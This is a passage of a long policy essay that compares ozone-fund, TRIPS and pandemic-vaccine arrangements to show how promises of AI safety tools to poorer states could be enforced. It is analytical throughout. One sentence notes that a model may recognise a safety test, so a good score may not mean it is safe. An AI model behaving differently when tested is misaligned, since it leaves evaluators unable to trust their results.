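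In 2016 members extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate. Almost all members have met their first HFC targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). However, the Secretariat is reporting on its own treaty, and the first target was easy for most developing countries. From 2024 they only had to keep their HFC use at or below a baseline, set at their recent HFC use plus 65% of an earlier HCFC allowance. Their first cut, of 10%, is due in 2029.

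Governments also report their own figures, some of which scientists can check by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of CFC-11, which no country was supposed to be producing any more, were rising again. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

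The method doesn't resolve every case. Scientists now find more HFC-23, a by-product of making certain refrigerants, than countries' reports account for. At Kigali, members asked for more analysis and encouraged governments to share their measurements voluntarily. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions and postponed a decision on measures against illegal trade.

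### Patents on the substitutes

The Fund can also pay for patents, designs and royalties, and for research to adapt a technology to local conditions, according to the Ozone Secretariat. But it can't force a patent owner to license a technology. If a company asks $10 million for a process that the committee thinks is worth $3 million, the committee can refuse to pay, but the factory that needs it will still have no licence.

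Manufacturers in India and South Korea have complained that foreign owners of substitute technologies refused to license them or asked far too much. Outsiders can't easily judge these complaints, because the offers are usually confidential and a buyer may call any price unfair. An owner also has a commercial reason to refuse if the buyer would become a competitor. The treaty calls for governments to seek "most favourable conditions", but it doesn't specify what price would meet that standard or give buyers a right to sue owners.

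GRID-Arendal regards the Fund as a key factor in spreading technology, but it found few formal technology transfer agreements under the Protocol. This is probably because many factories got the technology by buying equipment. Walton, for example, switched to a common hydrocarbon that no single company controls. A manufacturer that wants to make a new refrigerant itself depends much more on the patent owner.

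C2ES (2015), an American climate think tank, suggested that the treaty's expert panel track the patents on important substitutes and their expiry dates, which would help buyers decide whether to pay now or wait. A government can also override a patent with a compulsory licence, as countries have debated doing for vaccines, but the licence doesn't require the patent's owner to explain how to run the process.

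### The promise in TRIPS

TRIPS took effect in 1995 and required most WTO members to protect patents and copyrights more strongly. The least-developed members got more time to comply. Under Article 66.2, developed members also "shall provide incentives to enterprises and institutions in their territories" to promote technology transfer to least-developed members, so that those members can "create a sound and viable technological base".

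The UN decides which countries count as least developed. Its list includes Malawi and Rwanda but not Kenya, Ghana or India, so no country has a duty to those three under this article. The article binds the United States but not China, the other frontier state, because the WTO treats China as a developing member.

The word "shall" in Article 66.2 creates a legal duty, but only to provide incentives. Suppose Britain offers to pay half the cost when a British company trains AI testers in Malawi. If no company applies, Malawi gets nothing, yet Britain can say it provided an incentive. The article doesn't define technology transfer or specify how large an incentive must be, and it places no duty on companies.

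By 2001 the least-developed countries had gained little from the article. At the Doha trade conference that year, ministers confirmed that the duty was mandatory and called for a way to monitor it. The WTO's TRIPS council set one up in February 2003. Developed members must submit a full report every three years and an update in each of the years between. They are supposed to describe each incentive, who can use it, which technologies companies have transferred and on what terms, and which least-developed countries have received them. The council reviews the reports at its last meeting of the year, where recipients can ask questions.

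In a 2008 study, Suerie Moon, a public health policy researcher, used the reports developed countries had submitted between 1999 and 2007 to test whether they had kept this promise. She checked whether the programmes they listed targeted least-developed WTO members and amounted to technology transfer. Many programmes barely targeted these countries or didn't target them at all. Governments had also reported irregularly and defined technology transfer differently.

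Moon's method probably makes the donors look better than they were, since she relied on their own descriptions and they had good reason to list anything that might count. It also can't show what would have happened without Article 66.2, because even a well-aimed programme might be ordinary foreign aid that the donor would have paid for anyway. The rule that ozone contributions must be additional addresses this problem.

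The reports are still of some use. Without them, Moon would have had to search the aid budgets of more than 20 governments, and Malawi's diplomats would have nothing to ask about. But the council can only discuss a poor report, not reject it or order the country to spend more.

### Why nobody has sued

WTO members can bring formal disputes against one another, and a winning country can eventually restrict trade with a losing country that refuses to comply. Yet no least-developed country appears to have brought a case under Article 66.2 of TRIPS.

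Malawi would struggle to prove that the United States provides too few incentives. The United States could list scholarships, training programmes and loan guarantees, and Malawi would have to explain why they weren't enough when the article sets no minimum. A panel might well find that a developed country with no incentives had broken its duty, but hardly any developed country is in that position.

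Winning might not help much either. Malawi could ask for permission to raise tariffs on American goods, but its market is too small for this to hurt American exporters much, and Malawians would pay the higher prices. Larger developing countries can threaten to stop protecting the other side's patents. Malawi would gain little leverage from that threat, because least-developed members don't have to apply most of TRIPS until July 2034. A losing government can also stall by appealing, since the WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019.

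Malawi would also be suing a country that gives it aid and could withdraw trade preferences. Bangladesh is apparently the only least-developed country that has started a WTO dispute. In 2004 it challenged Indian duties on its batteries, and India later dropped them. Bangladesh could point to an exporter losing money to a specific tariff, which made its case much easier to argue than one about a failure to provide incentives.

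| | Multilateral Fund | TRIPS Article 66.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Richer members | Developed WTO members |
| What they must do | Pay a set share of an agreed budget | Provide incentives, with no minimum |
| Who can detect a breach | Anyone who reads the list of payments | Someone who studies every report |
| What a recipient can do | Vote in the committee, or give notice that it can't comply | Ask questions, or bring a costly dispute |
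| How domestic politics can interfere | A parliament can refuse the money | A government can relabel existing aid |

The recipients' bargaining power explains much of the difference. If developing countries stopped complying with the Protocol, people in donor countries would get more skin cancer, whereas Malawi bears nearly all of the loss if technology transfer to it fails.

### Which of the ozone conditions hold for AI

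In the 1980s a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Regulators knew whom to deal with, and DuPont could expect to profit from selling substitutes once CFCs were banned. The most advanced AI models also come from a few companies, and those with good safeguards could gain from a rule that required everyone to use such safeguards. But many more firms build services on these models. A treaty that bound only the largest developers would not cover, for example, a local company selling an untested health chatbot in Malawi.

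Governments disagree much more about the harm from AI than they did about ozone. By the late 1980s scientists had measured the ozone hole over Antarctica and traced it to CFCs. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage wherever it escapes, so every donor had a selfish reason to pay for cuts in Bangladesh. Donors benefit in a similar way from protecting model weights from theft, but they gain very little from a Burmese-language filter.

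Compliance would also be harder to measure than it is for CFCs, because air samples can reveal a secret CFC plant from hundreds of kilometres away, while an untested chatbot leaves no similar physical trace.

The lack of good substitutes on the market did not stop governments from agreeing to cut CFCs, and GRID-Arendal argues that the limits themselves sped up innovation. Requiring health chatbots to pass a safety test could likewise push companies to write better filters. However, engineers could tell fairly quickly whether a substitute such as cyclopentane made usable foam, while testers are much less sure that a good score means a model is safe, especially if the model can recognise the test.

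The Fund's method of calculating costs is also poorly suited to AI. It makes some sense to stop paying after a factory has been converted, because the conversion lasts. But filters need regular updates, so if a fund paid Malawi's extra costs for only one year, the health ministry would soon have an outdated filter.

Following the ozone fund's model would also require a duty whose cost someone could calculate. The ozone fund pays for compliance, so its committee can ask what a factory would have spent without the treaty. Poorer countries have no binding duty to test AI systems, so donors to the proposed AI capacity fund have no similar way to decide how much is enough. If Malawi had to test every public health chatbot before use, an accountant could quickly estimate the cost of translators, graders and model fees.

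The ozone treaty's trade restrictions would be the hardest part to copy. Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019) required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members by 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them by 1993. Later bans could cover products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty would therefore lose customers and suppliers in member countries, and it could get help from the Fund if it joined.

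For AI, the United States could threaten to withhold chips or hosted models from most countries. But the United States and China are the countries whose promises poorer states most need to enforce, and a state like Malawi can't threaten either of them. A large group of buyers, such as the European Union, India and Brazil, could do so by refusing to buy AI services from companies whose governments stayed outside a safety treaty. Those companies would lose enough money to complain to their governments. The buyers would need to act together, though, and India in particular might prefer to negotiate its own deal.

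The Protocol requires members to discourage exports of CFC technology to countries outside the treaty and bars them from subsidising those exports. These rules exempt equipment that captures, recycles or destroys the gases, and technology that helps develop substitutes, so outsiders could still get the means to pollute less. An AI treaty could likewise restrict outsiders' access to chips but not to filters and test suites, though its drafters would still have to decide whether to exempt cyber-defence models.

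## Vaccines and pathogen samples: contracts with manufacturers

The ozone treaty and TRIPS put duties on governments, although companies own most of the technology that poorer countries want. For influenza, the World Health Organization (WHO) instead signs contracts with manufacturers before a pandemic starts, and the vaccine makers among them promise a share of what they will produce. No pandemic has tested those promises yet. COVAX, which bought COVID-19 vaccines for poorer countries, made its deals with manufacturers during the emergency and delivered less than half of its 2021 target on time.

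### How COVAX fell behind

The WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, launched COVAX in April 2020. They wanted governments to pool their money, invest in several unproven vaccines at once and share the ones that worked. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and 92 poorer countries would get free or subsidised doses for 20% of their people. The target was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

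Rich governments mostly secured their own supplies first. Canada bought enough doses to vaccinate its people six times over, and the United States and Britain each bought enough to do so four times, according to *Achieving global mortality reduction targets and universal health coverage*. High-income countries reserved 83% of Pfizer-BioNTech's doses and 73% of Moderna's, according to *Understanding the challenges to COVID-19 vaccines and treatment options*. COVAX was short of cash at the time. Seth Berkley, who ran Gavi, said that donors had committed $2.4 billion by the end of 2020 but had paid only about $400 million (Michigan Public, 2021).

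Many of COVAX's early deals were also tentative. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* lists them:

- 170 million doses from AstraZeneca, under an advance purchase agreement
- 200 million from the Serum Institute of India, with options for up to 900 million more
- 500 million from Johnson & Johnson, under a memorandum of understanding
- 200 million from Sanofi and GSK, under a statement of intent
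- a right of first refusal on more than 1 billion doses of other vaccines

Without the Serum Institute options, these add up to just over 2 billion doses. But only the AstraZeneca and Serum Institute deals were supply agreements, and they covered 370 million, less than a fifth of the total. A memorandum of understanding usually records a plan, and a right of first refusal is worth little if the vaccine fails or the buyer can't pay.

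COVAX flew its first 600,000 doses to Ghana on 24 February 2021. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found in *How Covax failed on its promise to vaccinate the world* (2021) that nearly three-quarters of COVAX's early supply came from the Serum Institute of India. In March, infections surged in India and the government halted vaccine exports. COVAX then warned of delays to as many as 90 million doses over March and April. India did not announce until late September that it expected to resume shipments.

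Some countries had given people a first dose and now had no second dose for them. African countries received 18.2 million of the 66 million doses they had expected from COVAX in the first half of 2021, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*.

India's government overrode the Serum Institute's commitments to foreigners, as the American government did with Anthropic's in June 2026. India's reason was easier to defend, because Indians were dying of the disease the vaccine prevented. But COVAX could have prepared for an export ban. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, had noted in summer 2020 that COVAX might depend too much on Indian manufacturers. COVAX replied that rich countries had already booked the other factories. Price also mattered, because the Serum Institute charged about $3 a dose and other suppliers wanted 50% to 100% more.

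Rich countries offered some of their surplus, but by 24 September only 18% of the 785 million doses they had pledged to COVAX had arrived. Some doses reached African countries a few weeks before they expired. The Democratic Republic of the Congo returned more than a million doses that it could not use in time.

COVAX cut its 2021 target to 930 million doses (Health Policy Watch) and delivered 957 million (*COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*). Nearly a third of those, 309 million, came in December (Press Herald, 2022). After a year of vaccination, high-income countries had fully vaccinated about 70% of their people, while low-income countries had fully vaccinated 4% (Rawlings, Kim and Huvos, 2026, *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response*).

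COVAX eventually delivered 2 billion doses to 146 countries. CEPI (2025) cites an estimate that the doses saved 2.7 million lives in the countries eligible for free vaccine. CEPI helped run COVAX, so it has an interest in a high figure, but even a much lower one would be a large benefit.

### Trading virus samples for vaccine

Manufacturers need recent samples of a flu virus to make a vaccine that matches it. A network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO collects the samples and passes them on. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Indonesian officials feared that their own people would not be able to afford the vaccine. Many health experts called the refusal dangerous, but governments agreed to negotiate. In May 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza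 Preparedness Framework, which works in five steps.

1. A country that finds a flu virus with pandemic potential sends a sample to a laboratory in the network.
2. The laboratories study the virus and prepare material that manufacturers can use.
3. A company that wants the material signs a contract with the WHO and chooses what it will give in return.
4. Manufacturers that use the network also make a yearly payment, which the WHO spends mainly on preparing countries for a pandemic.
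5. When a pandemic starts, each vaccine maker hands over its promised share as it produces the doses. The WHO distributes them according to risk and need, giving priority to developing countries.

The standard contract, in the 2011 text from the WHO, requires makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs to choose at least two of six options:

| Option | What the company promises |
|---|---|
| A1 | To donate at least 10% of its vaccine output during the pandemic |
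| A2 | To reserve at least 10% of that output for the WHO at affordable prices |
| A3 | To donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments |
| A4 | To reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices |
| A5 | To license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms |
| A6 | To license it to them free of royalties, or to let the WHO do so |

The company and the WHO can set the vaccine shares anywhere between 5% and 20%. Companies that make other products, such as test kits, need to choose only one option from a similar list.

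The WHO has signed more than 100 of these contracts, according to its *15 years of PIP implementation*. Seventeen are with makers of pandemic flu vaccine. Rawlings and colleagues, who work for the WHO, estimate that these 17 companies would make 87% of the world's supply and have promised the WHO about 11% of that supply, or about 12.6% of their combined output. A company that took both vaccine options at the lowest rate would promise 10%, so the WHO does not seem to have got most of them to promise much more than the minimum.

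In the best case, the WHO would receive about 940 million flu vaccine doses in the first year of production, enough to protect less than a third of Africa's population at two doses each. COVAX delivered almost exactly as many doses in 2021, but the flu doses should start arriving with the first batches. If a company that promised 10% makes 20 million doses in its first month, it owes the WHO 2 million that month, even if governments have already ordered all 20 million.

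These doses do not exist yet, and *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* describes them as a "virtual vaccine stockpile". Rich governments have their own contracts with the same companies. In 2022 GSK had agreements for pandemic flu vaccine with the United States, the European Union and Canada as well as the WHO, according to European Pharmaceutical Review (2022). If GSK made less than it had promised in total, it would have to decide which customers to supply first, unless the contracts set the order.

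Manufacturers' yearly payments have totaled more than $350 million and supported work in 86 countries. Rawlings and colleagues report that 47 of the 48 countries that got help with regulating medicines later licensed at least one COVID-19 vaccine. They do not compare these countries with others that got no help, and many of the 47 would probably have licensed a vaccine anyway. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* says that the payments are not obligatory, though most manufacturers make them, and that some companies are frustrated by how little say they have over the spending. The main benefit so far has therefore come from the less binding part of the Framework.

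The Framework's leverage over companies may also be weakening, because some vaccines no longer require a sample. In January 2020 Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine from a genetic sequence that Chinese scientists had posted online. The flu contracts cover physical material but not sequence data, as *Navigating the policy landscape* explains. In 2019 the WHO's members extended the contract requirement to some indirect uses of samples, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* (2022). But a company that works only from a published sequence may have no reason to sign.

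### Whether anyone could enforce the promises

The flu contracts are more precise than most of COVAX's early deals, but a producing state's government could block either kind of delivery.

| | COVAX | Influenza contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | Manufacturers, under deals of varying firmness, and donor governments that had only made pledges | Each manufacturer, to the WHO |
| How exact is it? | Fixed numbers of doses, many of them options or intentions | A percentage of output, due as the company produces it |
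| Who can detect a breach? | Countries saw that doses were late but often could not find out why | The WHO, if it knows how much each factory makes |
| What remedy follows? | Mostly a search for doses elsewhere | Binding arbitration |
| Can domestic law override it? | Yes, as India's export ban did | Yes, through the same kind of ban |

Health ministries could easily see when a delivery was late, but COVAX found it harder to know whether the manufacturer had a good excuse. A Gavi board paper (2021) lists technical delays, export bans and manufacturers serving other customers first among the causes. Only the last is clearly the company's choice, and the evidence for it is in the company's own order book. A contract for a share of output is also hard to check, because the company could understate how much it makes. Regulators that approve each batch could help the WHO check production.

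The states that supply the samples are not parties to the flu contracts, so if a company withheld its 10%, Indonesia would have to ask the WHO to bring the case. Under the 2011 text, unresolved disputes go to arbitration, but the two sides must agree on the conditions, and a ruling that took six months would come after the first wave of deaths. The WHO could threaten to refuse the company new samples, but the company might not believe it, because refusing them in a pandemic would cut the world's supply of vaccine.

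An export ban is the larger danger. Rawlings and colleagues acknowledge that the contracts are subject to national export rules and that hoarding by rich countries would significantly undermine the Framework. The WHO is still better protected than COVAX was in early 2021, because it has contracts with 17 companies and none of them supplies three-quarters of its doses. Having many suppliers would help much less if several producing countries banned exports at once.

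### Sharing the know-how

A country that can make its own vaccines doesn't depend on another country's exports. In June 2021 the WHO chose a group in South Africa to learn to make mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer sell, and to teach manufacturers in other countries. Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, would develop the process, and the Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed non-profit, would handle the contracts.

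Moderna and the Pfizer–BioNTech partnership declined to teach the hub their methods. Moderna did promise "never" to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents in lower-income countries, according to Citeline's *Global Summit Hears Pledges To Cut Pandemic Vaccine Development Times*. That removed a legal risk for manufacturers in those countries, but a patent does not contain everything manufacturers need to know, such as how to keep the size of the tiny fat droplets that carry the mRNA uniform in a large tank.

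Afrigen's scientists used published information about Moderna's vaccine to make a small laboratory batch by February 2022. The companies' refusal therefore didn't stop them from copying the vaccine. But bulk production and testing take much longer, and Afrigen's version had not reached human trials when the WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023.

The hub's work remains useful because the funding came with a duty to share. Under an agreement of January 2022, Afrigen gave the Medicines Patent Pool rights to its data, know-how and patents, and the right to pass them on. The Medicines Patent Pool passes them to Biovac, a South African manufacturer, under a separate contract (Medicines Patent Pool, 2025). In January 2023, the Medicines Patent Pool agreed to transfer mRNA technology to the Institut Pasteur in Dakar, Senegal (Medicines Patent Pool, *Amendment and Restatement Agreement to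 the mRNA Vaccine Technology Transfer Agreement*, 2024). The American government, by contrast, paid Moderna nearly $1 billion to develop its vaccine without requiring it to teach foreign manufacturers.

Finding customers has been another problem. Moderna planned a factory in Kenya but put the project on hold in 2024, citing a lack of orders from Africa. In October 2025, the Medicines Patent Pool (2025) announced the hub's second phase, which includes developing other vaccines and treatments that the hub's partners need in their regions. Without regular work, a factory will struggle to keep its trained staff until the next pandemic.

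### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. The treaty is meant to be legally binding, but governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, and it takes effect only after 60 of them ratify it. In January 2025, President Trump had already ordered the United States to leave the WHO and the talks.

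The treaty's article on technology transfer requires governments to promote and facilitate it "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly. Moderna could therefore still refuse to teach Afrigen, and South Africa would have no claim against Moderna. The treaty may have more effect through public money. According to CEPI, the treaty requires governments to attach access conditions, such as affordable prices and technology transfer, to the research they fund. A company that accepts such a grant would be bound by its terms.

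The provision on output is firmer. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer must aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of its production of vaccines, treatments and tests. It must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for the WHO at affordable prices. In a 2023 draft, the 20% was only one of several options, according to Knowledge Ecology International (2023). But the final text covers only manufacturers that take part, and the annex has to specify which ones must do so and when their duties begin.

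Developing countries want companies to accept binding terms before they receive samples or sequences. More than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025 (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The African countries propose a "federated" system, in which each country or region keeps its own samples and data. A manufacturer would have to sign a contract with the WHO before using the samples or data.

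The European Union, home to several large manufacturers, proposes a "hybrid" system that would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules. It and other industrialised countries object to imposing full duties on every user from the start of research. Suppose three scientists at a start-up want to download a sequence to test an idea that will probably fail. If they first had to accept duties designed for a company like Pfizer, they might drop the idea or get the sequence elsewhere. Drug companies have long argued that researchers need pathogens without waiting for talks about benefits.

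Developing countries can reply that a company has little reason to promise anything once it has what it needs. A contract could meet both concerns by having the start-up agree from the start to duties that begin only when it sells a product. Pakistan, speaking for a group of WHO members, rejected the argument that companies can get sequences anyway. It said that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). This is a fair point for a company that wants legal certainty, but in an emergency a company may well start with whatever it can download, as Moderna did.

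Reports differ on how far the EU opposes contracts. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, says the EU opposes standard contracts, but Buder describes binding contracts as part of the EU's own proposal. The EU probably accepts binding contracts but wants the WHO to negotiate each one separately, within minimum rules. In May 2026 the WHO's members gave the negotiators another year and told them to develop "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO", which makes a purely voluntary system less likely.

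The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 with reports of progress but no annex. Three more rounds will follow between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), and members hope to finish by May 2027. They have not yet decided whether the new system should exclude influenza, as Ramakrishnan (2026) notes in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. The treaty's 20% provision will not be binding until the treaty takes effect.

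### What states could offer for AI safety tools

Indonesia had bargaining power in 2007 because manufacturers needed its samples, could not easily get them elsewhere, and would need new ones whenever the virus changed. A non-frontier state that wants AI safety tools could look for something similar to trade.

Language data only partly fits this description. Malawi could offer recordings and labelled examples in Chichewa, which has far less text online than English. But the company would keep its copy, so Malawi could sell it the same data only once. The company might also ignore Chichewa or train its filter on languages with more data, as *CREST* did. Hindi data would be worth more to a company because its market is larger, but it is also much easier to find.

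Test results keep their value longer. If Malawi's testers keep their questions secret, a company cannot train its model on them and has to return to the testers with each new version. Small languages also matter for safety elsewhere, because an English-speaking criminal can use translation software to send a request in Kiswahili. If the testers told a company about a gap like the one the institutes' joint test found in Kiswahili, the company could close it for everyone and give the testers early access to its models in return.

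The testers' bargaining power would still be limited, because a company that needed a Chichewa test could hire its own speakers and run the small study budgeted earlier. Vaccine manufacturers had no equally cheap way around Indonesia's refusal. States also need skilled staff to produce good tests, so this trade would favour Kenya or India over a country with no testers.

Incident reports take less skill to produce, and a company often cannot collect the information itself. It can read the messages sent to its hosted chatbot, but it won't know that a patient in Lilongwe followed the chatbot's advice and ended up in hospital. If people run a downloaded model, the company can't read the messages either. A new kind of fraud that first appears in Nigeria may reach Britain a month later, so the British government might pay more for early warning than an AI company would. Some companies may prefer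 not to receive reports, since a victim could use them in court.

States could bargain better by pooling what they can offer. A flu vaccine maker deals with the WHO because the WHO's network holds samples from many countries. An African testing centre, such as the one Rwanda has offered to host, could hold secret tests in 20 languages and negotiate for all the countries that supplied them. It could also follow the WHO's rule of distributing benefits by need, so that a country with nothing to trade would still get a filter. However, *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* warns that even the WHO has proved a weaker bargainer than its members expected.

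Withholding information can lead to deaths, as critics told Indonesia. If Malawi did not report a chatbot that recommended a dangerous dose of a malaria drug, patients in Zambia might get the same advice. States would do better to share urgent incident reports freely and bargain with their language data and secret tests, which they can withhold without putting anyone in immediate danger.

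## How an access clause in an AI treaty could be made to hold

Most of the AI treaties that researchers have proposed since 2023 aim to stop companies from building dangerous systems, and treat access to AI mainly as a reward for joining. If a supplier broke an access clause in such a treaty, international law would give a country like Malawi few useful remedies. A drafter would do better to make the supplier hand over tools and money before a crisis, while it has little reason to refuse.

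### What the proposed treaties would require

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a full draft treaty that would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Under Article VII, states would "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to spread AI's benefits worldwide. A government could probably satisfy this by sending a diplomat to meetings. If a state such as Malawi complained about another government, the two would have to negotiate or agree on another peaceful method under Article XII, so the accused government could refuse to go to court.

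Article VIII of the same treaty is firmer and would require states to report evidence of dangerous AI development and what they learn about dangerous capabilities. Malawi might get useful warnings from this, although the article doesn't specify how soon a state must report or to whom.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". Government AI safety institutes would audit the largest models, and states would have to pause the development of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. The treaty could make a non-frontier state such as Malawi safer, but it would not oblige anyone to give Malawi safety tools. The paper treats benefit-sharing as an incentive for states to sign, and one of the two most promising, along with trade.

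*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) comes closer to a real duty. The states that gain most from advanced AI "would be obligated to contribute" to programmes that spread the benefits, though O'Keefe doesn't specify how much. Recipients could choose between options such as subsidised use of models, help with adapting them to local needs, training and cash. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and software. This threat would worry Malawi far more than the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

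*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a state unless it followed an international agency's safety rules. As outlined, the agreement would permit sales to compliant states but not require them. If Ghana passed every inspection and manufacturers sold all their chips to richer customers, Ghana would have no grounds for complaint.

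The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that fears superhuman AI would kill everyone, has published a draft agreement with similar rules on chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have a technical body approve chip sales between members by default and refuse sales to outsiders by default. This makes it easier for members to buy chips, but it doesn't oblige anyone to sell to them. A council initially made up of the United States and China would supervise the technical body, and either country could veto its decisions.

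Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggest buying access through a Frontier AI Collaborative. It would pool money from member states and development programmes and sign contracts with AI companies, much as Gavi does with vaccine makers. The contracts could cover, for example, tools that find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure. If a company failed to provide the agreed service, the Collaborative could take it to court or arbitration. However, Ho and colleagues leave the terms of these contracts open, and the rights of a member state such as Malawi would depend on the Collaborative's rules.

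### What a wronged state could do

Suppose a better treaty clearly required the United States to send Malawi an updated filter every March, and one year it didn't arrive. Malawi could suspend the treaty, stop performing some other duty it owed the United States, or go to court.

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state specially affected by a "material breach" of a multilateral treaty can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. A material breach includes the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Malawi would have trouble showing that a filter was essential to a treaty about limiting dangerous AI, though a drafter could solve this by declaring the access clause essential in the text. Suspension would still achieve little. The United States would lose little if Malawi stopped sending it incident reports, and Malawi might lose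 whatever else the treaty gave it.

Malawi could also take a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to push the violator back into compliance. It would first have to call on the United States to comply, and its response would have to be proportionate and peaceful. Malawi could, for example, stop honouring an aviation agreement, but this would put little pressure on the United States because American airlines hardly use its airports. The European Union could do real damage with countermeasures because American companies earn a great deal there.

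A group of states would have more leverage, but international lawyers disagree about whether a state may take countermeasures over a breach that injured only another state. Drafters could avoid this dispute too, by stating that a supplier breaches its duty to every member if it withholds a tool from one.

An international court can hear a case against a state only if that state has consented to its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court of Justice in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it over its support for rebels, and China has never given such consent. The AI treaty would therefore need its own article sending disputes to the Court or to arbitrators.

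Iran's 1955 friendship treaty with the United States had an article of this kind. Iran sued when Washington reimposed sanctions in 2018, and in October of that year the Court issued an interim order requiring the United States to let through medicines, food, and the parts and services that keep civil aircraft safe. This may be the closest any international court has come to ordering a state to allow the supply of safety tools. The American government replied that its sanctions already exempted such goods, and announced the same day that it was leaving the treaty.

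The UN Security Council can enforce the final judgments of the International Court of Justice, but in 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution that called on the US to obey the judgment Nicaragua had won against it.

### When the supplier pleads security

Even a court with jurisdiction might excuse the supplier on security grounds. The WTO's main agreement on trade in goods lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". For decades governments argued over whether the words "which it considers" exempted such decisions from review.

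In April 2019, a WTO panel ruled for the first time on whether it could examine a country's security reasons for restricting trade. In that case, Russia – Traffic in Transit, Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel could not examine its reasons, and the United States, which was not a party to the dispute, took a similar view.

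The panel disagreed and decided for itself whether an emergency existed. It found one in the 2014 collapse of relations between Russia and Ukraine. It then let Russia define its own security interests, as long as Russia did so in good faith, asked only whether the restrictions were a plausible way to protect them, and ruled in Russia's favor.

Two later WTO panels rejected security defences at least in part. In 2020, one ruled that Saudi Arabia, which had cut ties with Qatar, could not cite security to justify failing to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. In 2022, the other found no emergency that would justify American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States kept the tariffs and stalled the case by appealing to the WTO's understaffed appeal body.

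If panels under an AI treaty reasoned the same way, they would probably protect access to harmless tools better than access to dangerous ones. Cutting off a model that finds software flaws is a plausible security measure during a wave of attacks by a hostile state, but cutting off a filter for Chichewa health questions is not, unless the supplier can point to something unusual. However, Ukraine waited about two and a half years for its ruling, and after a wait that long, Malawi's filter would be badly out of date even if Malawi won.

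### Whether a supplier would keep its promise in a crisis

Courts are slow and easy to ignore, so a supplier will keep its promise mainly when breaking it would cost it more than it would gain. The following calculation shows how a crisis can change this. The figures are illustrative and could be in millions or billions of dollars.

Suppose cooperation under the treaty is worth 1 a year to the supplier, and the supplier values each year's benefit at 0.9 of the year before. From next year onwards, cooperation is worth

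0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

The calculation assumes that everyone notices a breach, that a breach ends cooperation for good, and that the supplier considers only its own gains and losses. In a normal year, the supplier might save 2 by withholding the tools but would lose 9 when cooperation ended, so it keeps its promise. In a crisis, withholding them might be worth 20, perhaps because the supplier wants its best engineers and models for its own hospitals and banks, so it breaks the promise.

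Now suppose the supplier has left a deposit of 12 with a third party, which it forfeits if it breaks the promise. It would then lose 9 + 12 = 21 by breaking the promise, so it delivers. The table shows how easily the supplier's decision can change.

| Situation | Cost of breaking the promise | Gain from withholding | Does the supplier deliver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deposit | 9 | 20 | No |
| Deposit of 12 | 21 | 20 | Yes |
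| Deposit of 12, with a half chance of losing it | 15 | 20 | No |
| Deposit of 12, but cooperation resumes after three years | 14.4 | 20 | No |
| Deposit of 12, and the supplier values next year at only 0.8 | 16 | 20 | No |
| No deposit, but cooperation is worth 2.5 a year | 22.5 | 20 | Yes |
| No deposit, but the supplier delivered three-quarters of the tools in advance | 9 | 5 | Yes |

A supplier that expects to negotiate its way out of the penalty will treat the deposit as smaller than it is. If it thinks it has only a 50% chance of losing the money, the deposit must exceed 22. A president who leaves office next year may also care little about cooperation ten years from now. Recipients that need the tools will be tempted to forgive a breach quickly.

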